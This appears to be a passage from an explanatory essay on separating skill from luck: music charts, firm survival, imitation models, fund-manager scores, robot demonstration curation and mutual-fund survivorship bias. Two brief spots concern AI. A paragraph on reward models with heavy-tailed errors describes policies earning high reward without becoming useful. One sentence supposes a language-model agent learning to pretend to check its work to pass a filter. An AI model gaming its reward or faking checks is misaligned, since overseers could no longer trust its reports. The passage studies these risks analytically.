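Data from outside the laboratory also suggest that top performers are not always the best ones to copy. *A normative theory of luck* cites an analysis by Liu of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard Hot 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. This is close to the right test for a record label deciding whom to sign, but a second hit also depends on marketing and fashion, so it is an imperfect measure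 of talent. The same article cites a 2023 study by Keuschnigg and colleagues in which the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. However, cognitive tests leave out much of what makes someone good at a well-paid job, and the top earners may have had more of that.

As with volatility, a learner who knows how strong the reinforcement is can allow for it. In the ten-round game, if someone is known to have played independent rounds, a perfect score means a 98 per cent chance of higher skill. In *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* (2021), Denrell and Liu accept that the 2012 mechanism does not apply when everyone knows that reinforcement in an industry is strong. But they find another anomaly in that case, in the middle of the ranking.

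When a product's sales depend on both quality and popularity, a good product ends up with a high market share if customers happen to choose it early and a fairly low one if they don't. A poor product ends up with a medium share if it is lucky and almost none if it isn't. A medium share is therefore a bad sign, because it usually means that a poor product was lucky early on. As market share increases, expected quality rises, dips in the middle and then rises again, so in this case the top product does have the highest expected quality.

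Denrell and Liu found this pattern when they compared the cinema sales of action and adventure films with the films' ratings on the Internet Movie Database. Dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas and so get less of a head start, showed no dip. *A normative theory of luck* looked for the same pattern in academic citations by asking researchers to vote between pairs of papers. Among management papers, those with roughly 250 to 400 citations did worse than some less cited ones. This evidence is weak because the pool had only 64 papers, and citations and votes were positively correlated (0.44) across the whole range.

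Allowing for reinforcement requires knowing how strong it is, and past records may not reveal that. A gambler's results fluctuate, but someone whose early luck led to further success has a long, smooth run, just as a very talented person would. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that for every model that explains a set of success histories by talent, some model of self-reinforcing luck predicts exactly the same histories, and vice versa. More years of data on the same careers therefore cannot show which model is right.

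Repeating the same competition can show how much luck affected who came out on top. In an online experiment by Salganik and colleagues, which Denrell and Liu describe, visitors could listen to and download 48 songs. The researchers split the visitors into eight groups, and each group saw only its own downloads. A song that independent listeners had rated as middling became the most popular in one group, and an observer who saw only that group would have taken it for the best song. Outside a laboratory, few learners can watch the same career play out eight times, although an AI developer can repeat a training run with a different random seed.

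### What survivors teach

So far the learner has seen every record. When the learner can't see failures, risky practices look better than they are, as Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Suppose every steady or wild agent with a record below zero goes out of business. Half of the wild agents survive, with an average record of 3.2, and 84 per cent of the steady agents survive, with an average of 1.3. A learner who compares the survivors will conclude that wildness adds nearly two points to performance, when wild agents actually perform one point worse on average.

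The learner doesn't have to look only at stars to make this mistake. An average over all the survivors, carefully calculated, gives the wrong answer too. The remedy is to count the dead, or at least to know how many agents of each kind started. (In laboratory experiments, people who can see others' results do tend to copy risk-takers.)

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated an industry of 50 firms to test whether survival, particularly over a long time, is a sign of skill. Each firm has a skill of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and its performance is skill plus luck. A firm draws its luck once, on entry, and keeps it for life, as if a fortunate start had permanent effects. In every period, the worst-performing tenth of firms close and new ones replace them.

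When luck followed a bell curve, the proportion of highly skilled firms rose steadily, as "survival of the fittest" would suggest. When the researchers drew luck from a distribution with much longer tails (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), the proportion rose at first, then fell, and ended near its starting level of 50 per cent. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived 20. This "paradox of selection" arises even though every firm draws its luck from the same distribution and skilled firms are more likely to survive each period.

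This happens because each round of closures raises the performance a firm needs to survive. When luck is long-tailed, a firm needs some help from skill to reach a moderate threshold, but reaching a very high one takes enormous luck, and an extra point of skill then makes almost no difference. If firms need a performance of at least 1 to survive, two thirds of the survivors are highly skilled. At a threshold of 10, the proportion falls to 53 per cent. If luck followed a bell curve, it would be 76 per cent at the lower threshold and nearly all at the higher one, because a bell curve's tail thins out so fast that an extra point of skill matters more as the threshold rises.

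The earlier proof that better records indicate higher expected skill under equal luck therefore requires luck with thin tails, as in a bell curve. Long tails alone are still less harmful than unequal luck. They make the top record nearly uninformative, so copying its holder is about as good as copying someone at random, while in the steady-and-wild example copying the top performer is much worse than copying at random.

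Luck must also last for the paradox to appear. When Denrell and colleagues gave every firm new luck in each period, the share of skilled firms rose throughout, even with long tails, because skill helped firms survive each new draw. When luck instead accumulated from period to period, the share declined if enough firms closed each time. How much of this applies to real industries depends on how long-tailed their luck is. A distribution with one degree of freedom is an extreme choice, with tails so long that it has no average.

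AI training has a close parallel. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a program that grades answers in place of a human, while a penalty limits how far the trained model drifts from the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors have light tails, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become more useful. The researchers found that the reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

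### What happens when everyone imitates

The arguments above concern one learner who takes other people's records as given. If everyone imitates, the imitation itself changes who succeeds. De Domenico, Caccioli and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation vs Serendipity in Ranking Dynamics*, simulated 250 agents who choose among 100 actions for 500 rounds. Every agent has a randomly drawn skill between 0 and 1 at each action. Its payoff in a round is

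payoff = own skill at the action × share of all agents now using that action

An agent repeats its action with a probability equal to its payoff. Otherwise, it picks an action at random with probability q or imitates with probability 1 − q, choosing each action with a probability equal to the share of agents currently taking it.

When q is low, everyone ends up on the same action. Above a threshold, q*, the agents spread out over many actions. The change is abrupt, and the researchers derived the threshold for a simplified version with two actions and the same skill, α, for everyone. If f is the share of agents using one of the actions, then

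rate of change of f = (2f − 1) × [α(1 − q) f(1 − f) − q(1 − α)/2]

An even split, f = ½, is always a resting point. If the bracket is positive there, any small lead grows, and if it is negative the lead shrinks. The sign changes at

q* = α / (2 − α)

or one third when α is ½. If agents who reconsider choose at random more than a third of the time, neither action can dominate. At q = 0.2 one action holds about 85 per cent of the agents, and at zero it takes everyone, although the two are equally good.

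In the full simulation, heavy imitation produced the highest total payoff and the most inequality, and De Domenico and colleagues found no correlation between an agent's payoff and its skill. Their definition of skill, an agent's average over all 100 actions, explains much of this. Once every agent performs the same action, payoffs depend only on skill at that action, which has a correlation of just 0.1 with average skill. Since skill at the winning action varies evenly from 0 to 1, about 29 per cent of agents collect half the payoffs. These agents are good at that action, but they are lucky that the crowd settled on it. When agents choose at random more often, they try many actions, and payoffs begin to follow average skill.

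The model is weaker evidence against copying the top performer than it may appear. Its agents follow the crowd without looking at anyone's payoff, and the crowd is worth following because the researchers made popularity part of the payoff. Imitation also doesn't always lead to a bad outcome. Each action has a value to society, which affects where agents start, and with no random choice, about a fifth of the simulations ended on an action of below-average social value. The model does show how a ranking can become less informative because people act on it, which can't happen in Schlag's population because payoffs there are fixed.

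### Whom to copy instead

According to the University of Warwick, Denrell and Liu advise learning from the "second best", whose circumstances were probably less extreme and whose results are therefore better evidence of skill. Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* calls this the "more is less" effect, meaning that the more exceptional a performance is, the less there is to learn from it.

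The second tier is hard to find. It began at around 40 successes out of 50 in the simulated game and just below the top 20 in the music charts. Among a hundred agents, some steady and some wild, the agent ranked about 43rd has the most promising record, while the agent ranked second is just as wild as the winner. When reinforcement is strong and equal for everyone, as with action films, a learner who moves down from the top can end up in the dip. Someone who knows enough about the sources of luck to find the right tier could usually correct the records for luck directly and copy whoever then ranks first.

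A learner can instead copy what most agents with records above zero have in common. Since 63 per cent of these agents are steady, the learner picks up the steady method. This is less reliable than choosing from the ideal band, where 80 per cent are steady, but it doesn't require knowing where the band is. Copying the majority fails when an unknown number of failed agents have disappeared, or when most agents do something only because others did it before them.

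The remaining option is to copy nobody and experiment. De Domenico and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes do better with their own strategies, and a population needs some independent choice for its rankings to reflect ability. But experimenting is slow and often expensive for an individual, and a beginner with no method may gain by copying almost any competent person. Liu adds that a manager who understands luck can use the argument without imitating anyone, by hiring people wrongly blamed for failures and selling star business units to buyers who expect the success to continue, if shareholders tolerate decisions that look odd.

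None of this advice suits a field such as baseball, where a season's results are fairly reliable and luck affects everyone about equally, so the top team is the one to study. Even low reliability alone does not justify avoiding winners. Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026), in *Selecting the Best*, analysed an organisation that wants to pick the abler of two competitors but can measure their performance only coarsely. They found that the best selection process still favours whoever performs strongly early on, even when noise is much larger than the difference in ability. To prefer a lower-ranked agent, a learner needs some reason to think the leader's luck differed in kind from everyone else's, such as unusually large bets or an early break that kept bringing advantages.

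## The case for judging conduct instead of results

A fund manager makes hundreds of decisions in a year, but the fund's annual return is a single number. A learner who can see the decisions has much more evidence than one who sees only the return. On the third view, the learner should estimate skill from how agents act and give less weight to their results.

### What watching the decisions adds

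In the earlier example of a thousand agents, skill varied by 1 point a year and luck by 5, so a one-year record had a reliability of only 0.04. Suppose each agent also makes 200 decisions a year. The average agent gets 60 per cent of them right, agents' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and every extra 5 percentage points adds one point of return. A judge who can recognise a good decision can count how many each agent makes. Luck adds a standard deviation of about 3.46 percentage points to the measured rate, so its reliability is 5² / (5² + 3.46²), or about 0.68. An observer of results would need more than 50 years of returns to reach the same reliability.

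The drawback of judging conduct is that it requires a judge who knows what a good decision looks like. The judge must also rate each decision without knowing how it turned out, or luck will affect the ratings. The table shows how two kinds of mistake change the judge's ratings.

| What the learner sees in one year | Share of the variation that comes from skill |
|---|---|
| The result only | 0.04 |
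| 200 decisions, graded perfectly | 0.68 |
| 200 decisions, with three in ten misgraded at random | 0.24 |
| 200 decisions, graded by a judge who also favours a certain style | 0.40 |

Random mistakes cancel out over enough decisions, but a bias does not. In the last row, the judge likes a style that is unrelated to skill but affects agents' ratings as much as skill does. However many decisions the judge sees, at most half of the variation in ratings will come from skill. Comparing two years of ratings, which is how the reliability of records is tested, won't reveal the bias. The ratings would have a correlation of 0.81 because the judge has the same taste in both years.

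Even this biased judge does far better than one year of results. But the example assumes that the favoured style is unrelated to skill, and a judge who prefers the worse style can do more harm than having no judge. So the third view depends on where the standard of good conduct comes from.

### Taking the standard from other managers' records

Cohen, Coval and Pástor (2002), in *Judging Fund Managers by the Company They Keep*, judged skill by the records of other people who act in the same way. In their example, basketball players who shoot with two hands have averaged eight successes in ten shots, and those who shoot with one hand have averaged four. Two more players, one using each method, have both made four of their first five shots. It makes sense to bet on the two-handed player, because the other has probably been lucky.

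For fund managers, the technique is the choice of stocks. The method has two steps:

quality of a stock = average record of the managers who hold it, weighted by the share of each manager's portfolio that it makes up

manager's score = average quality of the stocks held, weighted by their shares of the manager's portfolio

A manager's record here is the fund's alpha, the part of its average return that market movements do not explain. The table shows an example with four managers and two stocks.

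| Manager | Share in stock X | Share in stock Y | Own record (points a year) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | +4 | 2.25 |
| B | 25% | 75% | +4 | 0.75 |
| C | 100% | 0% | +2 | 3.00 |
| D | 0% | 100% | −4 | 0.00 |

Stock X has a quality of 3 and stock Y a quality of 0. A and B have the same record, but A's score is three times B's because B's largest holding is also D's only holding. C has the highest score, although its record is half as good as A's. The scores and the records both average 1.5, but the scores are much closer together, so the method also shrinks records towards the group average.

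The method is less noisy because it judges each manager using the results of every manager with overlapping holdings. Cohen and colleagues found that its scores for American share funds were on average four to eight times as precise as ordinary alphas, with the largest gains for funds with short histories. They also simulated managers whose true skill they knew. With 300 managers and 50 stocks, the ranking by score had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking by skill, compared with 0.67 for returns alone. With only ten managers, there were few results to pool, and returns alone sometimes did better.

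A precise score can still be inaccurate, however. By the holdings score, 1,076 funds had significantly positive ability before costs and only three had significantly negative ability. A second version of the method, which compares managers' recent trades instead of their holdings, found about as many bad managers as good ones. The holdings score pulls each manager's estimate towards a shared average and narrows its margin of error, so if that average is slightly above zero, many managers will look significantly skilled.

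A more serious difficulty is that managers who own the same stock also share its luck. If stock X has a lucky year, all its holders get better records, which raises the quality of X and in turn their scores. Stocks that have recently risen tend to keep rising for a while, a pattern investors call momentum, so a score inflated by luck can still predict returns in the short term.

The 2002 version of the paper found this pattern. Each quarter from 1977 to 2000, the researchers sorted funds into ten groups by their scores over the previous year and followed them for the next quarter. The top group beat the bottom one by 8.6 points a year after adjusting for market risk. After also adjusting for momentum and other styles, the gap was 1.6 points and not statistically significant. Ordinary alphas gave almost the same gaps, 8.3 and 1.4 points.

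The version that Cohen and colleagues published in 2005 reached a different conclusion, reporting that fund returns were strongly predictable and that the measure contained information about future returns that standard measures do not. According to Rekenthaler (2020), in *In Good Company*, when funds were ranked by the most successful form of the measure, the top tenth beat the bottom tenth by 7.36 points a year, even after adjusting for momentum. When a finding changes this much between drafts, it may depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test, so a repeat on new data is better evidence than either version.

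The fund research company Morningstar carried out such a repeat with global share funds, almost 100,000 of them by the end. Its researchers sorted funds into fifths, and Morningstar (2020) reported these returns in the period that followed:

| Group of funds | Later annual return, sorted by past alpha | Later annual return, sorted by holdings score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 6.61% | 5.64% |
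| Second lowest | 7.36% | 7.21% |
| Middle | 7.74% | 7.53% |
| Second highest | 7.89% | 7.67% |
| Highest fifth | 7.37% | 8.94% |

Sorting funds by past alpha separated the top and bottom groups by 0.76 points, and the funds with the best records did worse than the two groups below them. Sorting by holdings separated the top and bottom groups by 3.30 points, and returns rose from each group to the next. This is good evidence that conduct can predict results better than past results do.

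It is much less clear that a saver could profit from this measure. The researchers recalculated the scores every quarter, and funds change their holdings. They also scored American funds once, in September 2016, and kept the groups unchanged for three years. Morningstar reported that the top fifth beat comparable funds by only about 0.4 points a year. The ten or twenty highest-scoring funds did about as well as average. The gap between the top and bottom fifths was about half a point, and it tripled when the researchers also sorted by past performance, though this was a single trial. The measure may also have become less useful over time. *Out-of-Sample Performance of Mutual Fund Predictors* (2021) found that variables known to forecast fund performance lost at least half their predictive power after the periods in which researchers first tested them.

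### Taking the standard from agreement

Robot developers often have recordings from people of unequal ability and no reliable ranking of them. One response is to weight each demonstration. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021) describes earlier methods that learned a confidence weight for each action, so that the policy copied good actions more closely. Cao and Sadigh added a second weight for whether the learner can physically do what the demonstrator did, since a robot arm with three joints can't follow every movement of an arm with seven. But their method needs to know the return each demonstration earned, so it still relies on results.

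Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, removed that requirement. Their method, ILEED, needs to know only who gave each demonstration. It assumes that there is one ideal policy and that less expert people follow it less closely:

probability of an action = expertise × its probability under the ideal policy + (1 − expertise) / number of possible actions

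An expertise of 1 means following the ideal policy exactly, and 0 means choosing at random. Both the ideal policy and each agent's expertise are unknown at the start, so training adjusts them together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. A better estimate of the policy makes it easier to tell who follows it, which in turn helps determine whose actions should shape the policy. If every expertise is fixed at 1, the method becomes ordinary behavioural cloning.

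Judging conduct works because experts agree with each other more than novices do. Suppose there are four possible actions and one is best. Two people with an expertise of 0.9 will choose the same action 86 per cent of the time, while two with an expertise of 0.1 will do so 26 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. A lone expert can also stand out by acting consistently in similar situations.

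Agreement among demonstrators doesn't always reveal the ideal policy. If everyone takes the same action 70 per cent of the time, the ideal policy might be to take it always, with the other 30 per cent being mistakes, or to mix actions in those proportions. Beliaev and colleagues proved that the method can recover the ideal policy when demonstrators differ and situations call for overlapping skills, but only if the developer already knows which skills each situation requires.

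ILEED did best in a simulated world that matched its assumptions. In a game of avoiding obstacles, one demonstrator followed a trained policy 99 per cent of the time and nine others acted almost entirely at random. Behavioural cloning earned an average reward of 0.18 out of a possible 1, and ILEED earned 0.91. In a second simulation, each of three demonstrators was expert at one of three tasks and nearly random at the other two. ILEED combined their strengths and earned 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best single demonstrator.

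Human data are a harder test, because people's mistakes are seldom random. The researchers used recordings of six people operating a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Two were good at it, two were fair and two were poor.

| Whose demonstrations | Success rate with behavioural cloning | Success rate with ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| The two worst | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| The two fair | 45.3% | 53.3% |
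| The two best | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

The baseline for ILEED was cloning with a network that had memory. If ILEED helped mainly by discounting weak demonstrators, its gain should have been largest for all six operators together, where ability varied most, but that gain was zero. The gains were largest, at 7 to 8 points, within pairs of similar ability, and only 3 to 4 points when the researchers combined two pairs of different ability, so something else may explain them. Cloning all six operators also worked better than cloning only the two best, because the weaker operators contributed 200 of the 300 demonstrations and the benefit of those extra examples outweighed the harm from their mistakes.

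Chess provides better evidence that the method can detect expertise. The researchers took endgames with only kings and pawns from about 10 million online games and divided the players into five groups by rating. ILEED estimated each group's expertise without access to the rules, the ratings or who won. Its estimates rose in the same order as the ratings, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, though the top two groups were almost tied.

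### Taking the standard from the learner's own success

A third source is the effect that a demonstration has on whoever learns from it. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied this idea to robot data in which every demonstration had ended in success. Success filtering would keep all of them, however clumsy or lucky. CUPID chooses among them in five steps:

1. The developer trains a policy on all the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
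2. The robot attempts the task a number of times with this policy. Each test run scores +1 for success and −1 for failure.
3. For every action in every test run, the developer estimates how much each demonstration made that action more or less likely.
4. The developer combines these estimates into one score for each demonstration.
5. The developer drops the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or adds those with the highest scores from a new batch, and trains again.

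The third step could in principle be done by retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn, but that would take hundreds of training runs. CUPID uses influence functions instead. These estimate from the trained network how its output would change if one training example counted slightly more. The fourth step is then

score of a demonstration = average over test runs of (outcome × average influence of the demonstration on the run's actions)

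A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. This scoring requires someone to define success, but not to describe a good demonstration.

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each and on three tasks with a real robot arm, with 120 to 160 each. One of the real tasks was to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the others picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. When trained on the data CUPID selected, the robot succeeded 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

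In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf without knocking down a book stacked on top of it. The original policy had learned to rely on the colour of the background, which happened to correlate with one way of pulling in the demonstrations. CUPID raised the policy's success rate from 44 to 84 per cent. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts, but the 40-point difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

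The benefit of removing demonstrations depended on the task. In a simulated task with two arms, the researchers combined CUPID with a measure of demonstration quality, and a policy trained on fewer than a third of the demonstrations beat a published policy trained on all of them. In the easiest task, about 15 per cent of the data was enough. But when the task was to put a nut on a rod, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

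### How many test runs it takes

CUPID judges conduct, but it learns which conduct is good from a small set of results, so luck still affects its judgments. Suppose half of a robot's test runs follow a habit it picked up from certain demonstrations, and those runs succeed 40 per cent of the time while the others succeed 60 per cent of the time. With 25 test runs, the habit has roughly a 15 per cent chance of looking better. With 100 runs, the chance is about 2 per cent. If the true success rates are 45 and 55 per cent, the chance is about 31 per cent with 25 runs and 16 per cent with 100. So a few dozen runs can reveal a serious fault but not a slight one.

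Agia and colleagues point out that the method only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, which takes fewer runs than measuring each one's effect precisely. In their simulations, the ranking stabilized after 25 to 50 runs on the two simpler tasks and after 50 to 100 on the two-arm task. They acknowledge that the scores can be very noisy with few runs. They used 25 runs for the real robot.

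Outcomes sometimes contribute little, as the recycling bin task shows. Every test run failed, so CUPID had no successes to compare with the failures and simply marked down the demonstrations that had most shaped the robot's behavior. That worked because the other demonstrations contained a successful method. CUPID would have marked down the more common method even if both methods had been useless or the robot had failed for an unrelated reason, such as a weak grip.

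Later researchers have tried to reduce the noise or avoid test runs. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) found that adding up influences over a whole set of successful runs gave unstable scores. It instead scores each recorded action by its largest influence on any single action in those runs. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, ranked demonstrations by smoothness of movement, which requires neither test runs nor a trained policy. In their experiments, which included demonstrations by older adults at a retirement facility, policies trained on the smoother demonstrations succeeded more often than policies trained on all of them.

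Smoothness is easy to measure, but scoring demonstrators on it again favours a particular style. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that measures based only on the demonstrator's actions miss the structural defects that make policies worse. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) notes that developers usually check whether such measures detect known defects, but seldom check whether curating with them improves the resulting policy.

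*CuraEval* (2026) made that second check on recordings from operators of mixed skill, from the same public collection that ILEED and CUPID used. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the selected datasets it tested was better than the full dataset. One selection had looked beneficial, but the estimated effect reversed when the researchers changed how they evaluated the policies. These results fit the ILEED experiment, in which cloning all six operators succeeded. When data are scarce, a learner may lose more by ignoring mediocre demonstrators than by copying some of their faults.

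### Shared errors, unfamiliar methods and agents who know the test

Agreement is evidence of skill only if mistakes differ from person to person. Suppose three of ILEED's demonstrators always take the same wrong action, two always take the right one, and there are four actions to choose from. If the wrong action is ideal and the two experts act at random, the recorded actions in each situation are four times as probable as they would be if the right action were ideal and the other three acted at random. The method will therefore learn the mistake and give the experts the lowest possible rating. Bad habits picked up from the same teacher, or from each other, produce this kind of agreement. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of poor performance is simple and name other kinds of mistake as future work.

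A judge can also mark down a good method because it is unusual. In the recycling bin task, the researchers added their quality measure, which penalises demonstrations with erratic influence on the policy. Picking up the bin scored poorly because people did it in more varied ways than sliding it. The robot went back to sliding, and failed. A rival method that favours predictable demonstrations failed in the same way. Yet the quality measure improved results on a rope-tying task, where the variation came from clumsiness. Variability was a warning sign in the earlier example of steady and wild agents, but in the bin task it belonged to the better method, and the judge could not have told which case applied from the movements alone.

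Ye, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-evolved Imitation Learning in Simulated World*, found more direct evidence against rewarding resemblance to experts. They trained a robot policy on a few expert demonstrations, let it practise in a simulator and kept its successful attempts. A second network scored how closely each attempt resembled the demonstrations. Training on the successes least like the demonstrations produced better policies than training on the most similar ones or on a random selection, presumably because the unusual attempts taught the policy something new. But unusual behaviour could simply be bad if nobody checks whether it succeeds, and these attempts had all succeeded, so the finding supports using results and conduct together.

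Finally, agents who know the standard can learn to meet it without getting any better. A fund manager could buy the stocks that successful managers hold shortly before funds must report their portfolios. A robot operator paid for smooth movements could move smoothly and teach the robot nothing useful, and a language-model agent trained to pass a filter on its behaviour could learn to pretend to check its work. CUPID is harder to fool because a demonstration scores well only if it helps the robot succeed. The holdings score is untested against manipulation. In 2020 Rekenthaler knew of no investor who used it to choose funds, so managers had no reason to manipulate it in the years when it predicted returns well.

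## Do investment funds with good records keep doing well?

Few savers have the data to judge a manager by the records of others who invest similarly, so most go by past returns. Mutual funds pool savers' money and invest it for a fee, so a saver who buys into one copies the manager's decisions exactly without having to understand them. Researchers have monthly returns for American share funds back to 1962, which lets them test over a long period whether choosing by past returns works. In the model of skill plus luck, persistence between two periods of equal length equals reliability. This means that following funds after they have built up a record should show how much of that record was luck, as long as the data include the funds that closed.

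### The effect of leaving out closed funds

Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, studied 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end, 725 of them had disappeared, mostly because they merged into another fund or went into liquidation. These funds had earned about 4 points a year less than the survivors. An average over the survivors alone is therefore too high, and the error depends on how many years it covers:

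| Length of history (years) | Error from using survivors only (points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 1.04 |

The error grows because funds tend to close after several poor years. Most funds that had a bad return in the last year of the data are still on the list, but many that had one ten years earlier are gone. The older return has had more time to contribute to a decision to close the fund. Long histories are the most reliable for judging a single fund, but missing funds also distort them most.

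An error of one percentage point a year is large in this industry. In the full data, the average fund earned about 1.8 points a year less than its mix of stocks would predict, while the survivors fell short by about 0.8. A list of survivors would have hidden more than half the shortfall. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, from the fund company Dimensional, found something similar for 1991 to 2020, when the median American share fund fell short by 1.44 points a year and the median survivor by 0.84.

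Researchers correct for closed funds in quite different ways, according to the IAA Active Managers Council's *Rethinking Survivorship Bias in Active/Passive Comparisons* (2021). In an early study it describes, Elton, Gruber and Blake followed a dollar invested in each fund, and if the fund merged into another, they added the later returns to its record. The treatment of mergers matters because merged funds had usually done less badly than liquidated ones. In the data of Carhart and colleagues, liquidated funds trailed others with the same aims by 0.45 percentage points a month, while merged funds, which were more numerous, trailed by 0.19.

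### False streaks and false comebacks

Leaving closed funds out of the data can also make past winners appear to keep winning. Suppose 100 calm funds gain or lose 1 point each year with equal probability, and 100 volatile funds gain or lose 10. None has any skill, and any fund that loses 10 points closes. After two years, the survivors are all the calm funds and the 25 volatile funds that won twice. Among survivors, the funds that made money in the first year gain an average of 3.3 points in the second, while those that lost money average zero. The winners seem to have skill only because the data omit the volatile funds that won in the first year and lost in the second.

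Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that this effect could be strong enough to explain the evidence that past returns predict later ones. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, closely repeated their simulation. They created 600 funds with equal skill but different sensitivity to the stock market. The further a fund's sensitivity was from the market's, the larger its own random gains and losses. They removed the worst tenth of the funds each year for four years, which left 393, and ran the whole simulation 5,000 times. The half of the survivors that did better in one year tended to do better again the next.

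The pattern changed when Hendricks and colleagues sorted the surviving simulated funds into eight groups. The worst group did better in the following year than the groups just above it, so a graph of later results against earlier ones was J-shaped. Funds with stable returns seldom have very bad years, so a fund near the bottom is probably volatile, and volatile funds that survive have high average returns. In an earlier study of real funds by the same researchers, later results instead rose almost steadily from the worst group to the best, and the differences were much larger than in the simulation.

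They turned this contrast into a test, using an equation fitted to the funds' ranks:

later rank = b₀ + b₁ × earlier rank + b₂ × (earlier rank)²

b₁ should be positive if good performance really persists and negative if survivorship has created the pattern. The three researchers were defending their own earlier finding, but Carhart and colleagues later applied the test to survivors-only samples of real funds and got positive values every time.

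Survivorship bias can also make performance appear to reverse. Suppose all funds gain or lose 10 points a year with equal probability, and close only if they lose two years in a row. Every surviving fund that lost in the first year must have won in the second, while the first-year winners average zero in the second. Losers therefore appear to recover, although all the funds are identical. Carpenter and Lynch (1998), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, simulated funds designed to resemble the American industry and found that closures based on several years' results produced these false reversals even when some funds were more volatile than others. When closures were based on a single year, false persistence appeared, but it was never as large as the persistence found in studies of real funds.

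In the real data, too, leaving out dead funds made performance look less persistent. Carhart and colleagues sorted funds into tenths by their performance over three years, after adjusting for the kinds of stocks they held. In the following year, the best tenth earned 0.36 percentage points a month more than the worst when all funds were included, but only 0.19 more when the sample was limited to survivors. Leaving out the dead funds also made the average return look higher than it was.

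Even when every closed fund is included, an average that counts each fund's record equally is still distorted. Suppose 100 funds without skill gain or lose 10 points a year, and those that lose in the first year close. After two years, 50 funds have a record of −10, 25 have averaged +10 and 25 have averaged zero. The mean of the 100 records is −2.5, although the true average is zero, because unlucky funds close before their luck can even out. Research summarised by the CFA Institute (2013) calls this "reverse survivorship bias" and gives one estimate of 0.43 points a year.

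### What lay behind the winning streaks

The best-known study of persistence, Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), used an earlier version of the same data, with 1,892 funds. On the first of January each year from 1963 to 1993, Carhart sorted the funds into tenths by their returns over the previous year and followed each group for the next twelve months. The returns of the best and worst tenths were 24 percentage points apart in the ranking year and still 8 points apart in the following year.

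In the simple model, keeping a third of the gap would mean a reliability of about one third, far higher than the 0.04 for a one-year record in the earlier example. But that model treats any lasting difference as skill. The table shows how Carhart divided the gap into its causes, comparing the best tenth of funds with the worst tenth and with the second-worst tenth.

| Source of the gap in the following year | Best tenth against worst (points a year) | Best tenth against second worst (points a year) |
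|---|---|---|
| Kinds of stocks held | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Fund expenses and trading costs | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Unexplained | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 8.0 | 5.4 |

The stocks that mattered were those of small companies, those priced low relative to accounting value, and above all those with momentum, meaning their prices had recently risen. The top funds mostly happened to own many of the previous year's winners, rather than setting out to buy rising stocks, and those winners kept rising for a while. By the following year, the funds' tilt towards momentum had roughly halved. Funds that did seem to follow a momentum strategy had no great advantage, and Carhart concluded that trading costs used up the gains.

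So a fund's lucky choice of stocks carried over into the next year and looked like skill, whereas the simple model assumes that luck in one year is independent of luck in the next. Apart from the worst funds, the groups' returns no longer differed significantly after one year. More than 80 per cent of the funds in the top tenth dropped out of it the next year, compared with the 90 per cent expected from chance alone. Many of the winners fell straight to the bottom, which Carhart considered consistent with gambling. The volatile agents in the earlier examples behave the same way.

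A saver could still have gained from luck that lasted a year. Before sales charges, the top tenth of funds beat what their exposure to the overall market would predict by about 2.6 percentage points a year. But staying in the top tenth meant moving most of the money every January. In an average year, nearly two thirds of funds had sales charges, with an average maximum of 7.3 per cent. For those funds, a single switch could cost more than two years of the advantage.

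Costs were a more dependable guide. Each extra percentage point of annual expenses went with a fall of about 1.5 points in a fund's adjusted return, so expensive managers did not earn back their fees. The worst-performing tenth of funds charged 1.92 per cent a year, while the middle groups charged about 1.1 per cent. Costs did not fully explain the worst funds' results, which fell short by twice their expenses and estimated trading costs combined. This unexplained shortfall was the only substantial persistence left in Carhart's data. It gives savers a reason to avoid the worst funds, but little reason to pick the best. Fees are also published in advance, so savers can compare them without any performance record.

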